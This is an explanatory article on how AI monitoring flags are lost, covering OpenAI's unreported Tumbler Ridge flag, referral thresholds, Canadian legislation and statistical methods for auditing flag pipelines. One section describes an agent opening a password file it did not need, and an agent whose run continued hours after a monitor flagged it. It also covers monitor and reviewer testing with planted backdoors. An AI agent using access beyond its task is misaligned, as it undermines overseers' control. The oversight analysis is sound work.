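People disagree about who made the decision, and over whose objections. The claims come from three kinds of source, which deserve different amounts of trust:

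| | OpenAI has confirmed | The press reported | The lawsuits allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the flag | Human reviewers | About a dozen employees discussed it | The Intelligence and Investigations team |
| What they advised | The company considered a referral | Some urged senior managers to contact police | The team recommended contacting police |
| Who declined | The company, without naming anyone | Management | The global affairs team, with Altman's approval |

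The middle column comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story using unnamed sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the *Journal*'s account: the user described gun violence scenarios over several days, and some employees saw signs of possible real violence. Retellings of the *Journal* story differ on who decided whether to alert police. The Decoder says management did, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, writes as if the dozen employees did.

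The most specific claims, which are also the least certain, come from 30 complaints that people who had been at the school filed in a federal court in San Francisco on September 2, 2026. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the plaintiffs allege the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overrode the investigators. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. It alleges this "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand. Lehane isn't a defendant.

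OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon also denied that political or public relations concerns played a part, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. He did not say who made the decision. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news aggregator's account of a British public inquiry, reports testimony from another OpenAI official, Brian Fishman, that experts on the legal team make these judgements. This is consistent with Kwon's account, but the aggregator isn't a strong source and gets the month of the shooting wrong.

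The reporting line matters because it determines which concerns are weighed against a referral. Investigators may worry most about missing a killer, lawyers about disclosing private data without good reason, and a public relations team about headlines. The *Journal* reported that some of the people who had read the conversations wanted to call the police. If so, the company needed a rule for settling the disagreement and a record of who settled it and why, even if the lawsuits are wrong about Lehane.

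### Whether the decision was wrong at the time

The June conversations look like an obvious warning in hindsight, but the reviewers didn't know about the shooting, and they presumably also read many violent conversations from users who never hurt anyone. OpenAI says it saw no credible or imminent planning. The conversations were still under seal in early December, so outsiders couldn't check that judgement.

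One press report suggests that OpenAI had stronger evidence than its summary implies. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a *Mother Jones* report that OpenAI banned the first account over talk of an attack on a famous real shopping mall. If so, the user had named a place, although not the one she attacked. The timing would still be unclear, and so would whether the danger was imminent.

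It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, because the police already knew about her. According to Mint's *Canada school shooting*, officers had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns and detained her for assessment more than once. They had taken weapons from the home and later returned them.

This can support either side. Police had more direct evidence of risk than OpenAI did and still didn't prevent the attack, so a report about some ChatGPT conversations might have changed little. But each organisation lacked information the other had. The police didn't know about the violent scenarios, and OpenAI presumably didn't know about the guns or the police visits. Someone who knew about all of these would have had much better reason to act than either organisation did alone, and only a referral could have brought the information together.

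### What a ban does to later monitoring

Banning a user without calling the police withdraws a tool that the user might misuse, and it harms an innocent user far less than a police visit would. But if the user becomes more dangerous later, the company has no new messages from that account to flag, so its decision not to refer the user to the police becomes more or less final on the day of the ban.

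A banned user may also return with a new account. OpenAI had a system for recognising people it had banned, but according to O'Leary's letter, the company found the shooter's second account only after her name became public. Without a link between the accounts, anyone who reviewed the second one would not have seen the context that made the June conversations worrying. OpenAI has promised to improve how it detects returning users and to prioritise those who pose the highest risk.

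A hospital can keep a flag about a suspected cancer open until the CT report arrives, but no comparable event proves that a banned user is safe. An AI company therefore has reason to take more care when it bans someone. For example, a second person could review every case in which the company bans a user over violence but tells nobody else.

Leaving the account open so that staff can keep watching it would usually be worse. The company would be serving someone it considered dangerous while secretly monitoring them, which is closer to police work than to moderation.

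OpenAI's newer measures raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. These steps could interrupt a dangerous train of thought, but they help with escalation only if a person also looks at why the conversation ended.

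### The old threshold and the new one

In June 2025, OpenAI's test for a referral was whether a case involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The current test, as described in the April account, still requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but O'Leary writes that reviewers can now find such a risk even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

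This change is bigger than it sounds because people who intend violence don't necessarily explain their plans to a chatbot. Reviewers who wait for a target, a weapon and a date will refer very few of them. Letting reviewers infer the risk from a pattern of messages means they will refer more, but they will also be wrong more often. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

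The company made three related changes:

- Mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts helped it rewrite the criteria, and the mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases.
- At the ministers' request, it promised direct points of contact with Canadian police.
- It promised to reassess periodically the thresholds that its automated systems use to detect possible violence.

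The expert help is most relevant to what went wrong in June. Telling a violent fantasy from a plan is a specialised skill, and an outside clinician has less reason than an employee to think about the company's reputation. The police contact should get a referral to the right officers sooner, but it would have made no difference in June because OpenAI decided not to send one.

It is still unclear when the new criteria took effect. Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date and reported no answer. O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after the shooting, says the work with experts began "several months ago", so OpenAI was already revising its criteria before the attack. The date matters because, if the new criteria were in force by then, the June flag had come to qualify for referral after its case was closed, and nobody reopened it.

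A company that loosens its criteria can prevent this by reviewing the cases it rejected under the old ones, starting with the most serious. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI for such a review in March. Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon* quotes him as saying that Altman had confirmed it was under way. When BetaKit asked OpenAI about the review for *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a spokesperson described other steps but did not specifically confirm it.

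### Earlier referral, and what it costs

The case for referring more users to the police is that a missed referral may end in several deaths, while a needless one may bring an unpleasant visit. Police can also find out things that a chat company can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened a classmate. On this view, the company doesn't need to be sure before it reports a user, because the report only starts an inquiry.

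The opposing argument is that an unpleasant police visit is a serious matter, and that there would be a great many of them. Shortly after the shooting, 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert*, a Hungarian summary of the *Journal* report, relayed OpenAI's explanation that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unwarranted police involvement can cause people and their families. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. If they come to expect that writing about a dark thought may bring police to their door, some will stop, including people whom a calm reply or a crisis line number might have helped.

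More referrals may also require more surveillance. The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, about Canadian legislation, argues that no system can find the few dangerous conversations without examining a vast number of lawful ones. It also argues that people will avoid subjects such as terrorism, crime and mental illness as a result. The first point is true of any screening model. But OpenAI already scans conversations to enforce its rules, so a lower referral threshold mainly changes how many flagged conversations reach the police.

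Some invented numbers show where the two sides differ. Suppose a looser standard raised OpenAI's referrals tenfold, from 200 to 2,000 a quarter. Police around the world would receive about 22 a day, which is manageable. If one in 50 of the 1,800 additional reports concerned somebody who would otherwise have attacked someone, 36 would be real warnings and 1,764 would be needless. If police could prevent all 36 attacks, there would be 49 needless reports for each attack prevented, and many people would accept that.

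But police wouldn't prevent every attack. If they stopped one in ten, the ratio of mistaken reports to prevented attacks would rise to 490. If also only one report in 1,000 was right, it would be nearly 10,000. Few people would value a referral equally at both ends of that range, and nobody has published the figures needed to tell where OpenAI's cases fall. Neither the number of deaths in Tumbler Ridge nor the number of innocent people who write violent fiction is enough on its own to settle the argument.

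Rijo describes a case that illustrates the problem, from a report OpenAI linked to as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plans. A 36-year-old Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and they arrested him. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy.

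The referral may have saved a child's life. But the man denies guilt, and it may have put him in jail for nearly two months over words he would never have acted on. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the referral left out context that could have strengthened or weakened the case against him, because a remark can look different next to the question that prompted it. A referral should include both sides of the conversation, even though this discloses more of it.

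Companies also have options between staying silent and calling the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, describes discussions about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether police need to know. Independent assessors would remove the suspicion that a company had protected its image, and could refer some users to health services instead. However, more strangers would read private conversations. That seems acceptable for the small number of cases in which the company's own investigators disagree, but hard to justify for every flagged chat.

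### Canadian legislation and the court cases

OpenAI set its new threshold voluntarily and can change it again. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) noted in April that no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats they found. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, had already called for a national reporting threshold. Helen Hayes, a policy researcher at McGill University, said in a comment included in Freezenet's *Canadian Government Considers Expanding Online Harms Bill to Include AI* that staff who find credible signs of imminent harm should have a legal framework for what to do next, not just "a discretionary corporate judgment call".

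Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. It covers large chatbot services as well as social media, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). The first-reading text published by Parliament contains two provisions relevant to cases like Tumbler Ridge.

The first applies when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure a person. The chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill doesn't require the company to tell the police, but it lets the government add measures for such situations by regulation, which might include a reporting duty.

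The second would require each company to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", by which it decides whether to notify police about a risk of death or serious injury. The company would also have to report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything else that could harm an investigation.

This comes close to what Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, recommends in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. Geist would rather see AI companies explain their practices than report more people. Published criteria would let outsiders debate the threshold before a disaster. But the listed information covers only the notifications a company made, so it would not have revealed OpenAI's June 2025 decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account. Requiring each company to report how many cases its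 staff escalated but it declined to refer would fill that gap without identifying anyone.

A parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony on the bill left in early December and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to howardalaw (2026) in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*. The bill must then pass both the House of Commons and the Senate to become law.

The courts may produce evidence sooner. British Columbia joined the victims in suing OpenAI in California in September, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that the company failed to warn police after flagging the shooter's conversations. On December 3, a federal judge ordered the release of the chat logs. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI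 had wanted to keep them secret, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on stored communications. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons.

The ruling is about public access and doesn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The court is due to unseal the documents on December 8. They should show what the reviewers could have read in June 2025, but they may not show who decided against the referral. The company's internal messages would be more likely to show that.

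### Flags that allegedly led to no intervention

In the Tumbler Ridge case, people read the flag and discussed it. An earlier lawsuit, which Adam Raine's family filed against OpenAI in August 2025, describes a different kind of loss. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says the complaint alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had repeatedly flagged his messages, but no meaningful intervention followed. Edelson PC represents the family and leads the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, so this is one side's account. In court, OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

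In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the same month, OpenAI said that it sent the conversations of users who were planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who could ban accounts and involve the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

There are good reasons not to send flags about self-harm to the police. A police visit can frighten or endanger a suicidal person, and a parent or doctor is often better placed to help. But the flag still needs to go to someone, because otherwise it can only influence what the chatbot says next.

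A company that learns only from its most famous failure may fix the wrong stage of its escalation process. If the Raine allegation is correct, nobody was applying a referral threshold to the flags in that case, so a lower one would not have helped. The flags would have needed to go to a person with the authority to act. Adding reviewers would have done little for the Tumbler Ridge flag, which about a dozen employees had already discussed.

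OpenAI has since created a way to escalate some of these flags to parents. Those who link their account to a teenager's may now receive an alert when software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, OpenAI also notifies them if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that the alerts often came late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to a Reuters report in Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*. A late alert could mean that the software missed the first signs, that the case waited for a reviewer, or that the reviewer hesitated, and each problem would need a different fix.

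### Flags about a company's own agents

A company can use a similar chain for AI agents that work on its own systems. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent opens a file of passwords that it doesn't need. A monitoring model flags the action, a stronger model reads the full record of the agent's work, and an engineer decides whether to let the agent continue, reduce its permissions or stop it.

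The threshold for involving a person can be much lower for a company's internal agent than for a ChatGPT user. Pausing the agent delays some work, but the engineer can restart it if the flag was wrong. Reading its record may expose some colleagues' data, but not anyone's intimate confessions. The company also controls the evidence, so a reviewer who is unsure can check which files the agent changed or run the task again, which a chat company can't do when it doubts a user's intentions.

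Stopping one agent, like banning one account, may not prevent the same behaviour from happening again. Another copy of the model may start a similar task an hour later, and the next reviewer may not know about the first incident. The flag therefore also needs to reach someone who can change the model's training or permissions, and that person should search earlier records for the same behaviour.

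A programmer who wants a test repaired by the evening is a poor judge of whether the agent should keep going, and so is a manager with a product launch the next day. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that the only people looking at AI companies' safety systems are those who make money from them. He was talking about threats from users, but the conflict of interest is at least as strong when the flag concerns the company's own product. A company can guard against this by letting the reviewer stop an agent without a manager's consent, and by deciding in advance which incidents it will report to someone outside the company.

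## Testing a pipeline for lost flags

Most of the lost flags described so far were discovered because something went wrong afterwards. An evaluator can test a pipeline before that happens by counting its flags, sending known cases through it, sampling what it discarded, and comparing its flags with its final outputs. Counting takes the least effort, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a flag was right.

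### Do the counts add up?

Every flag that was open in the morning or created during the day should be closed, merged into another flag, or still open at midnight. Suppose the invented company with the filter draws up this ledger for a Tuesday:

| Entry | Flags |
|---|---|
| Open in the morning | 120 |
| Created during the day | 485 |
| **To account for** | **605** |
| Closed after the required action | 80 |
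| Rejected with a reason | 350 |
| Merged into another flag | 30 |
| Open at midnight | 108 |
| **Accounted for** | **568** |
| **Missing** | **37** |

An engineer compares the flags' identification numbers and finds the 37 that are missing. All concern payments and date from after 2 p.m. The filter's log shows 485 flags sent, but the review software's log shows 448 received, so the flags were lost between the two. At 2 p.m. a colleague had renamed the payments team's queue, and the filter kept sending flags to the old name. The old queue still accepted them, so the filter recorded every delivery as successful. The engineer corrects the queue name in the filter, moves the 37 flags to the right queue, and checks whether earlier name changes left others behind.

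Totals alone would not always reveal this. If the software had also duplicated 37 other flags, the ledger would have balanced, so matching the flags one by one is safer. A merged flag also needs a link to the flag that replaced it, because without one, a lost flag could be recorded as merged.

A US veterans' hospital in Spokane, Washington, had a similar routing problem on a much larger scale, with doctors' orders instead of AI flags. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) describes the problem, which followed the hospital's switch to a new record system in October 2020. Doctors chose a destination for each order from a list, and some choices didn't match the service they needed. The system accepted those orders as successful, then stored them in a queue the staff didn't know about. By June 2021 it had failed to deliver more than 11,000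 orders. VA reviewers later identified 149 cases of patient harm, two of them major.

In June 2022, the official in charge of the system told inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had checked it that morning and found 522. A tester should therefore take the counts directly from the system.

A ledger can only include flags that were raised. The Otago Daily Times' *Almost a million cervical cancer screening notifications not sent out* reports that a review of New Zealand's cervical screening register found 160,000 notifications that the register had triggered but not sent, and more than 800,000 that it had never triggered. Comparing triggered with sent notifications would reveal only the 160,000, so finding the rest requires a list of everyone eligible. In an AI pipeline, the equivalent is to check that the screening model examined every item that arrived.

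The intended recipients can't be relied on to notice when a finding doesn't arrive. Health New Zealand found in April 2026 that 180 radiology reports, some from 2023, had not reached the doctors who requested them. A GP quoted in Green's *HNZ blames IT error after 180 radiology reports weren't sent* said that the requesting doctor would generally notice a missing report, but a GP who was only meant to receive a copy wouldn't know to look for it.

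AI agents can also fail silently. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) found that 98 of the 554 AI workers in one run passed on nothing. Unless each worker has to record "no findings" explicitly, nobody can tell whether a worker that passed on nothing found no problem or failed to report one.

Errors also need their own row in the ledger. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system whose audit counted only failed checks, so it missed checks that had crashed and reported that everything was fine. Ordinary software is best for the counting. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) points out that a table that has lost rows can still look valid to a language model, while a simple row count will catch the loss.

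### Sending known cases through the whole chain

A balanced ledger shows that every flag has a recorded outcome, but the outcome may still be wrong. A hospital could check by adding an old X-ray with a confirmed lung cancer to a fictitious patient's record and sending it through the normal route. The test succeeds only if a request for a CT scan reaches the scanning department, where someone who knows about the test cancels it. A test that ended when the flag appeared on the radiologist's screen would skip most of the steps where flags get lost.

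The hospital should repeat the test in conditions that are likely to cause failures:

| Condition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Ordinary weekday | The CT request arrives before the deadline |
| Day after a software update | The same, with all the flag's details intact |
| Radiologist on leave | The flag goes to a named stand-in |
| Three o'clock on a Sunday morning | For an urgent case, the doctor on call gets a phone call |
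| AI tool switched off | Staff learn that the tool isn't working |

Wu's system failed in several of these ways. During a nine-hour outage, a quiet-hours setting silenced both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. Of the system's 827 automated checks, 67 had run for months without testing anything because the software looked for their code in the wrong field. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass. These failures come from one person's system, but it is easy to test any alarm by triggering it on purpose.

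People who review AI agents' work can be tested in a similar way. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies plant known flaws in that work, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and report the share that gets past both the monitoring models and the human reviewers. US airport security already projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the staff don't.

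Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has run such tests on monitoring models at Anthropic and OpenAI. They know of no published test of the human reviewers who come after those models. They warn that tests with planted flaws probably overstate how often real flaws are detected, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. Tests should therefore be unannounced and look like ordinary work.

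The difficulty of the test cases also matters. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a pipeline whose developers planted false signals that its checks were supposed to reject. The checks caught every obvious one, such as a report with an impossible value, in all 163 rounds, but in the first round they caught only 33% of a subtler group, which included real events that were already over. After the developers added more checks, the pipeline eventually caught all of these too. However, the developers seem to have used the same small set of cases throughout, so the checks may still miss some new ones.

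Testers should also record what happens to each case at every stage, partly because the final action can be correct even when a handoff was damaged. Singh and Pawar's checks missed some false company figures in the final report, but most of these had been detectable in the first agent's output. A tester who looked only at the final report might wrongly conclude that they were never detectable.

### Sampling what the pipeline discarded

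Known cases cover only problems the tester has thought of. To find others, someone has to read a random sample of what each stage threw away.

Suppose that a share *p* of the discards are real findings. The chance that a random sample of *n* discards contains none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the sample is indeed empty, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

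This is called a one-sided 95% upper bound. With 50 discards it is 5.8%: if more than 5.8% of all discards were real findings, a sample of 50 would contain none of them less than one time in 20. The sample can't rule out a rate of 5.8%, but that doesn't mean the rate is likely to be that high.

| Discards read, none real | Upper bound | Possible losses among 10,000 discards |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
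| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

For larger samples, dividing 3 by *n* gives almost the same answer. The formula also applies to test cases. If 20 known cases all lead to the right action, the pipeline could still fail on up to 14% of similar ones.

The calculation is valid only if the sample is random and the person reading it recognises every real finding. If the reader recognises only 80% of them, the bound for 50 discards rises from 5.8% to 7.3%.

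When a pipeline discards many items, a small percentage of mistakes can still be a large loss. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a review of AI benchmarks, used software that discarded 980,323 papers at the first stage, and its final collection contained 14,767. The author read 200 of the discards and found none that belonged in the review. If those 200 were a simple random sample, the upper bound on the share of relevant papers among the discards is 1.5%, or about 14,600 papers. The sample alone therefore can't rule out that the software discarded almost as many relevant papers as the review kept.

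Small samples are more useful when repeated. The invented company's filter deletes about 1,600 flags a day, of which nine or ten are real. A daily sample of 50 would contain no real findings on about three days in four, so a manager might conclude that the filter was harmless. Over a month, the company would read 1,500 discards and find about nine real ones, which is enough for a rough estimate of the loss.

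A purely random sample may also contain very little from a small but important category, such as the trust boundary violations that one filter deleted about half the time. The alternative is to sample each category separately and weight the results by size:

estimated share = Σ (*N_h* / *N*) × (*k_h* / *n_h*)

Here *N* is the total number of discards, *N_h* is the number in category *h*, *n_h* is the number of those that someone reads, and *k_h* is the number of those read that prove to be real. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) applied this method to 591 research papers that its authors had excluded for 41 reasons. A second reader, never the person who had excluded the paper, read 122 of them and found seven wrongly excluded. That is 5.7% of the sample, but the weighted estimate was 4.5% (95% interval 0.7% to 8.4%), because small categories made up more of the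 sample than of all 591 papers.

### Where a security screen lost real flaws

Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) screened all 48,682 skills in a public registry for accidental security flaws, then sampled what some of their filters had removed.

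Their main code screen had three stages. A pattern search kept skills that contained a risky command, data-flow analysis checked whether an agent's input could reach that command, and a last filter removed patterns known to be harmless. The researchers reviewed all 848 flagged skills by hand and confirmed 315.

| Stage | Discards sampled | Real flaws in the sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
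| Pattern search | 200 skills | 1 | 2.4% |
| Data-flow analysis | None | Unknown | None |
| Harmless-pattern filter | 50 findings | 0 | 5.8% |

The pattern search had discarded 15,320 skills that contained code. At 2.4%, up to about 370 of them could have been flawed, which is more than the 315 the study had confirmed.

The random sample had put an upper limit on the loss. Li and colleagues narrowed this down by searching the discards again with different rules, aimed at risky commands that the first search might have missed. The new rules produced 172 matches. After reviewing 90 of them, the researchers estimated that the first search had kept 89% of the flawed skills and lost about 39. Almost all the losses occurred because the search had skipped JavaScript files ending in .mjs or .cjs. Once they included those files, the researchers confirmed 32 more flawed skills and estimated that about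 five remained undiscovered. Nobody sampled the discards from the data-flow analysis, so neither check measured its losses.

The researchers also tested whether software could replace their review of the 848 flags. The counts below follow from their published percentages:

| Check | Flags left to read | Real flaws kept | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 848 | 315 | 0 |
| Simple fixed rules | about 750 | 314 | 1 |
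| Language model, shown the lines around the command | about 475 | 285 | 30 |
| Language model, shown the whole function | about 300 | 200 | 115 |

Showing the model more code made it stricter, and it lost nearly four times as many real flaws. Li and colleagues could measure these losses only because they had labelled every flag by hand. The labels aren't perfect. When a second author labelled the same 848 cases, the agreement score was 0.645, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

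A separate screen searched for skills that print passwords or other secrets where an agent can read them. Li and colleagues reviewed all 433 flags with signs of a secret in the surrounding lines and confirmed 22 leaks. They also checked a random sample of 100 of the 2,075 flags without such signs. Six were real, which suggests about 125 leaks among the 2,075 (95% interval roughly 58 to 259), probably several times as many as in the group they reviewed in full. In five of the six, the program read the secret in a different function or file, so searching more lines around the print command would not have helped.

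### Conversations that nobody flagged

Items the screening model never flagged need sampling too. They are easier to forget than discarded flags, and there are usually far more of them.

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of a public German chatbot. A separate AI model rated 1,803 of them as good and flagged 212 for review. With the conversations that had drawn negative feedback from users, a person had 224 to read. Two neurologists examined the 45 most worrying and confirmed five as critical. In three of the five, a user had expressed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot had not responded as intended.

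The same neurologists then read a random sample of 100 conversations that the model had rated good. Four contained critical errors, all about medicines. In one, the chatbot recommended an inappropriate drug for dementia in Parkinson's disease, and in a second, it confused one medicine with another.

Four out of 100 is 4%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. At that rate, about 72 of the 1,803 conversations rated good would have critical errors, and plausibly anywhere from 29 to 177. Even 29 is almost six times the five that the neurologists confirmed among the flagged conversations. A team that reviewed only flagged conversations would have greatly overestimated the chatbot's safety.

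The estimate applies only to conversations rated good, so Lange and colleagues warn against adding the four to the five to get an overall rate. Each neurologist read a different half of the sample, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. One person may have had several of the conversations, which would make the interval too narrow. The study didn't follow up with users, so it can't show whether anyone acted on the wrong advice.

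The sample is even less informative about rarer dangers. It contained no mishandled conversations about suicide, but by the formula above, up to 3% of the conversations rated good, or about 53, could have been of that kind. To look for them, a team would do better to search all the conversations for references to suicide and have a clinician read the matches.

### Comparing flags with final outputs

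The last check starts from the final output. Someone lists every case where it disagrees with a flag, and an independent expert decides which was right.

In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three AI tools on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists had already read each scan in 2022. The researchers re-examined the 385 scans that any radiologist or tool had marked as positive or uncertain, and found bleeding in 176. Both radiologists had missed the bleeding in eight of these, and at least one tool had caught it in each of the eight. The hospital wasn't using the tools in 2022, so no radiologist had ignored a flag, but a hospital that does use one could make the same comparison.

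Checking disagreements between a screening tool and a later reader needn't take much work. The best tool, Aidoc, caught six of the eight missed bleeds and wrongly flagged 39 scans, so re-reading only the scans that it flagged and the second radiologist called normal would have meant at most 45 scans in five months. The work grows quickly with a less selective tool or a broader definition of disagreement. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues had to review most of their chest CT scans, and LungIMPACT needed tens of thousands of expert reviews. Most teams should probably count only disagreements that would change what happens next.

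The expert should have no stake in the answer and, if possible, shouldn't know which verdict came from the AI. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, at least two expert pathologists settled each disagreement, but they weren't blinded, which could have influenced them. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), two authors checked a language model's sorting of research papers without seeing its verdicts or each other's. In the Parkinson's study, neither neurologist had financial ties to the chatbot's developer or to the foundation that ran it.

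This method can't find problems that everyone missed. Järlevi and colleagues didn't re-read the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three tools had called negative. If an expert read a random 300 of them and found no bleeding, up to about 35 missed bleeds could remain among the 3,517. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), possible misses surfaced when a later run with a newer model picked out 13 papers that all four original screening methods had passed over. Eleven were clearly irrelevant, but the other two needed a full reading to determine whether they were relevant.

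### Measures that can look good while flags are lost

These checks are too slow to run in full every day, so managers also need a few regular figures. Five are particularly useful, but each can improve while the pipeline keeps losing flags:

| Measure | How it can mislead | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags with a disposition | Software closes old flags, or staff reject them in bulk | Report automatic and bulk closures separately |
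| Time to first reading | Unread flags have no reading time, so the average omits them | Share read before the deadline, counting unread flags as late |
| Time to action | Staff count an order as an action, or omit cases in which nobody acted | Time until the action is complete, with unfinished cases included |
| Share of rejections later found wrong | Nobody looks for wrong rejections | Error rate in a random sample, with its size and upper bound |
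| Age of the oldest open severe flag | Someone lowers its severity, merges it or closes it | Include every flag that was ever rated severe |

Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring models flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. If a company in that position counted every automatic dismissal as a disposition, it could report dispositions for nearly all its flags even though people had read only about one in 2,000.

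The average time reviewers take to open a flag is also misleading, because it leaves out flags they never open. If reviewers open 80 of 100 flags within an hour and never open the other 20, the average is under an hour. If they instead open those 20 after a month, the average rises to about six days, even though the service has improved.

The measured delay also depends on when measurement starts. In the Parkinson's study, the AI model rated the conversations only after the 129 days were over, so a worrying conversation from the first day was not flagged for more than four months. A measure that started at the flag would leave out that delay. Pistillo and colleagues recommend measuring the time from the event to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. In an OpenAI incident they cite, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began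 reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. Measuring only the time to first reading would not count those two and a half hours.

The share of rejections later found wrong is the hardest figure to interpret, because a team that never checks its rejections will report zero. A team that starts sampling its rejections will probably see this figure rise at first, and a manager who rewards a low figure may discourage staff from checking.
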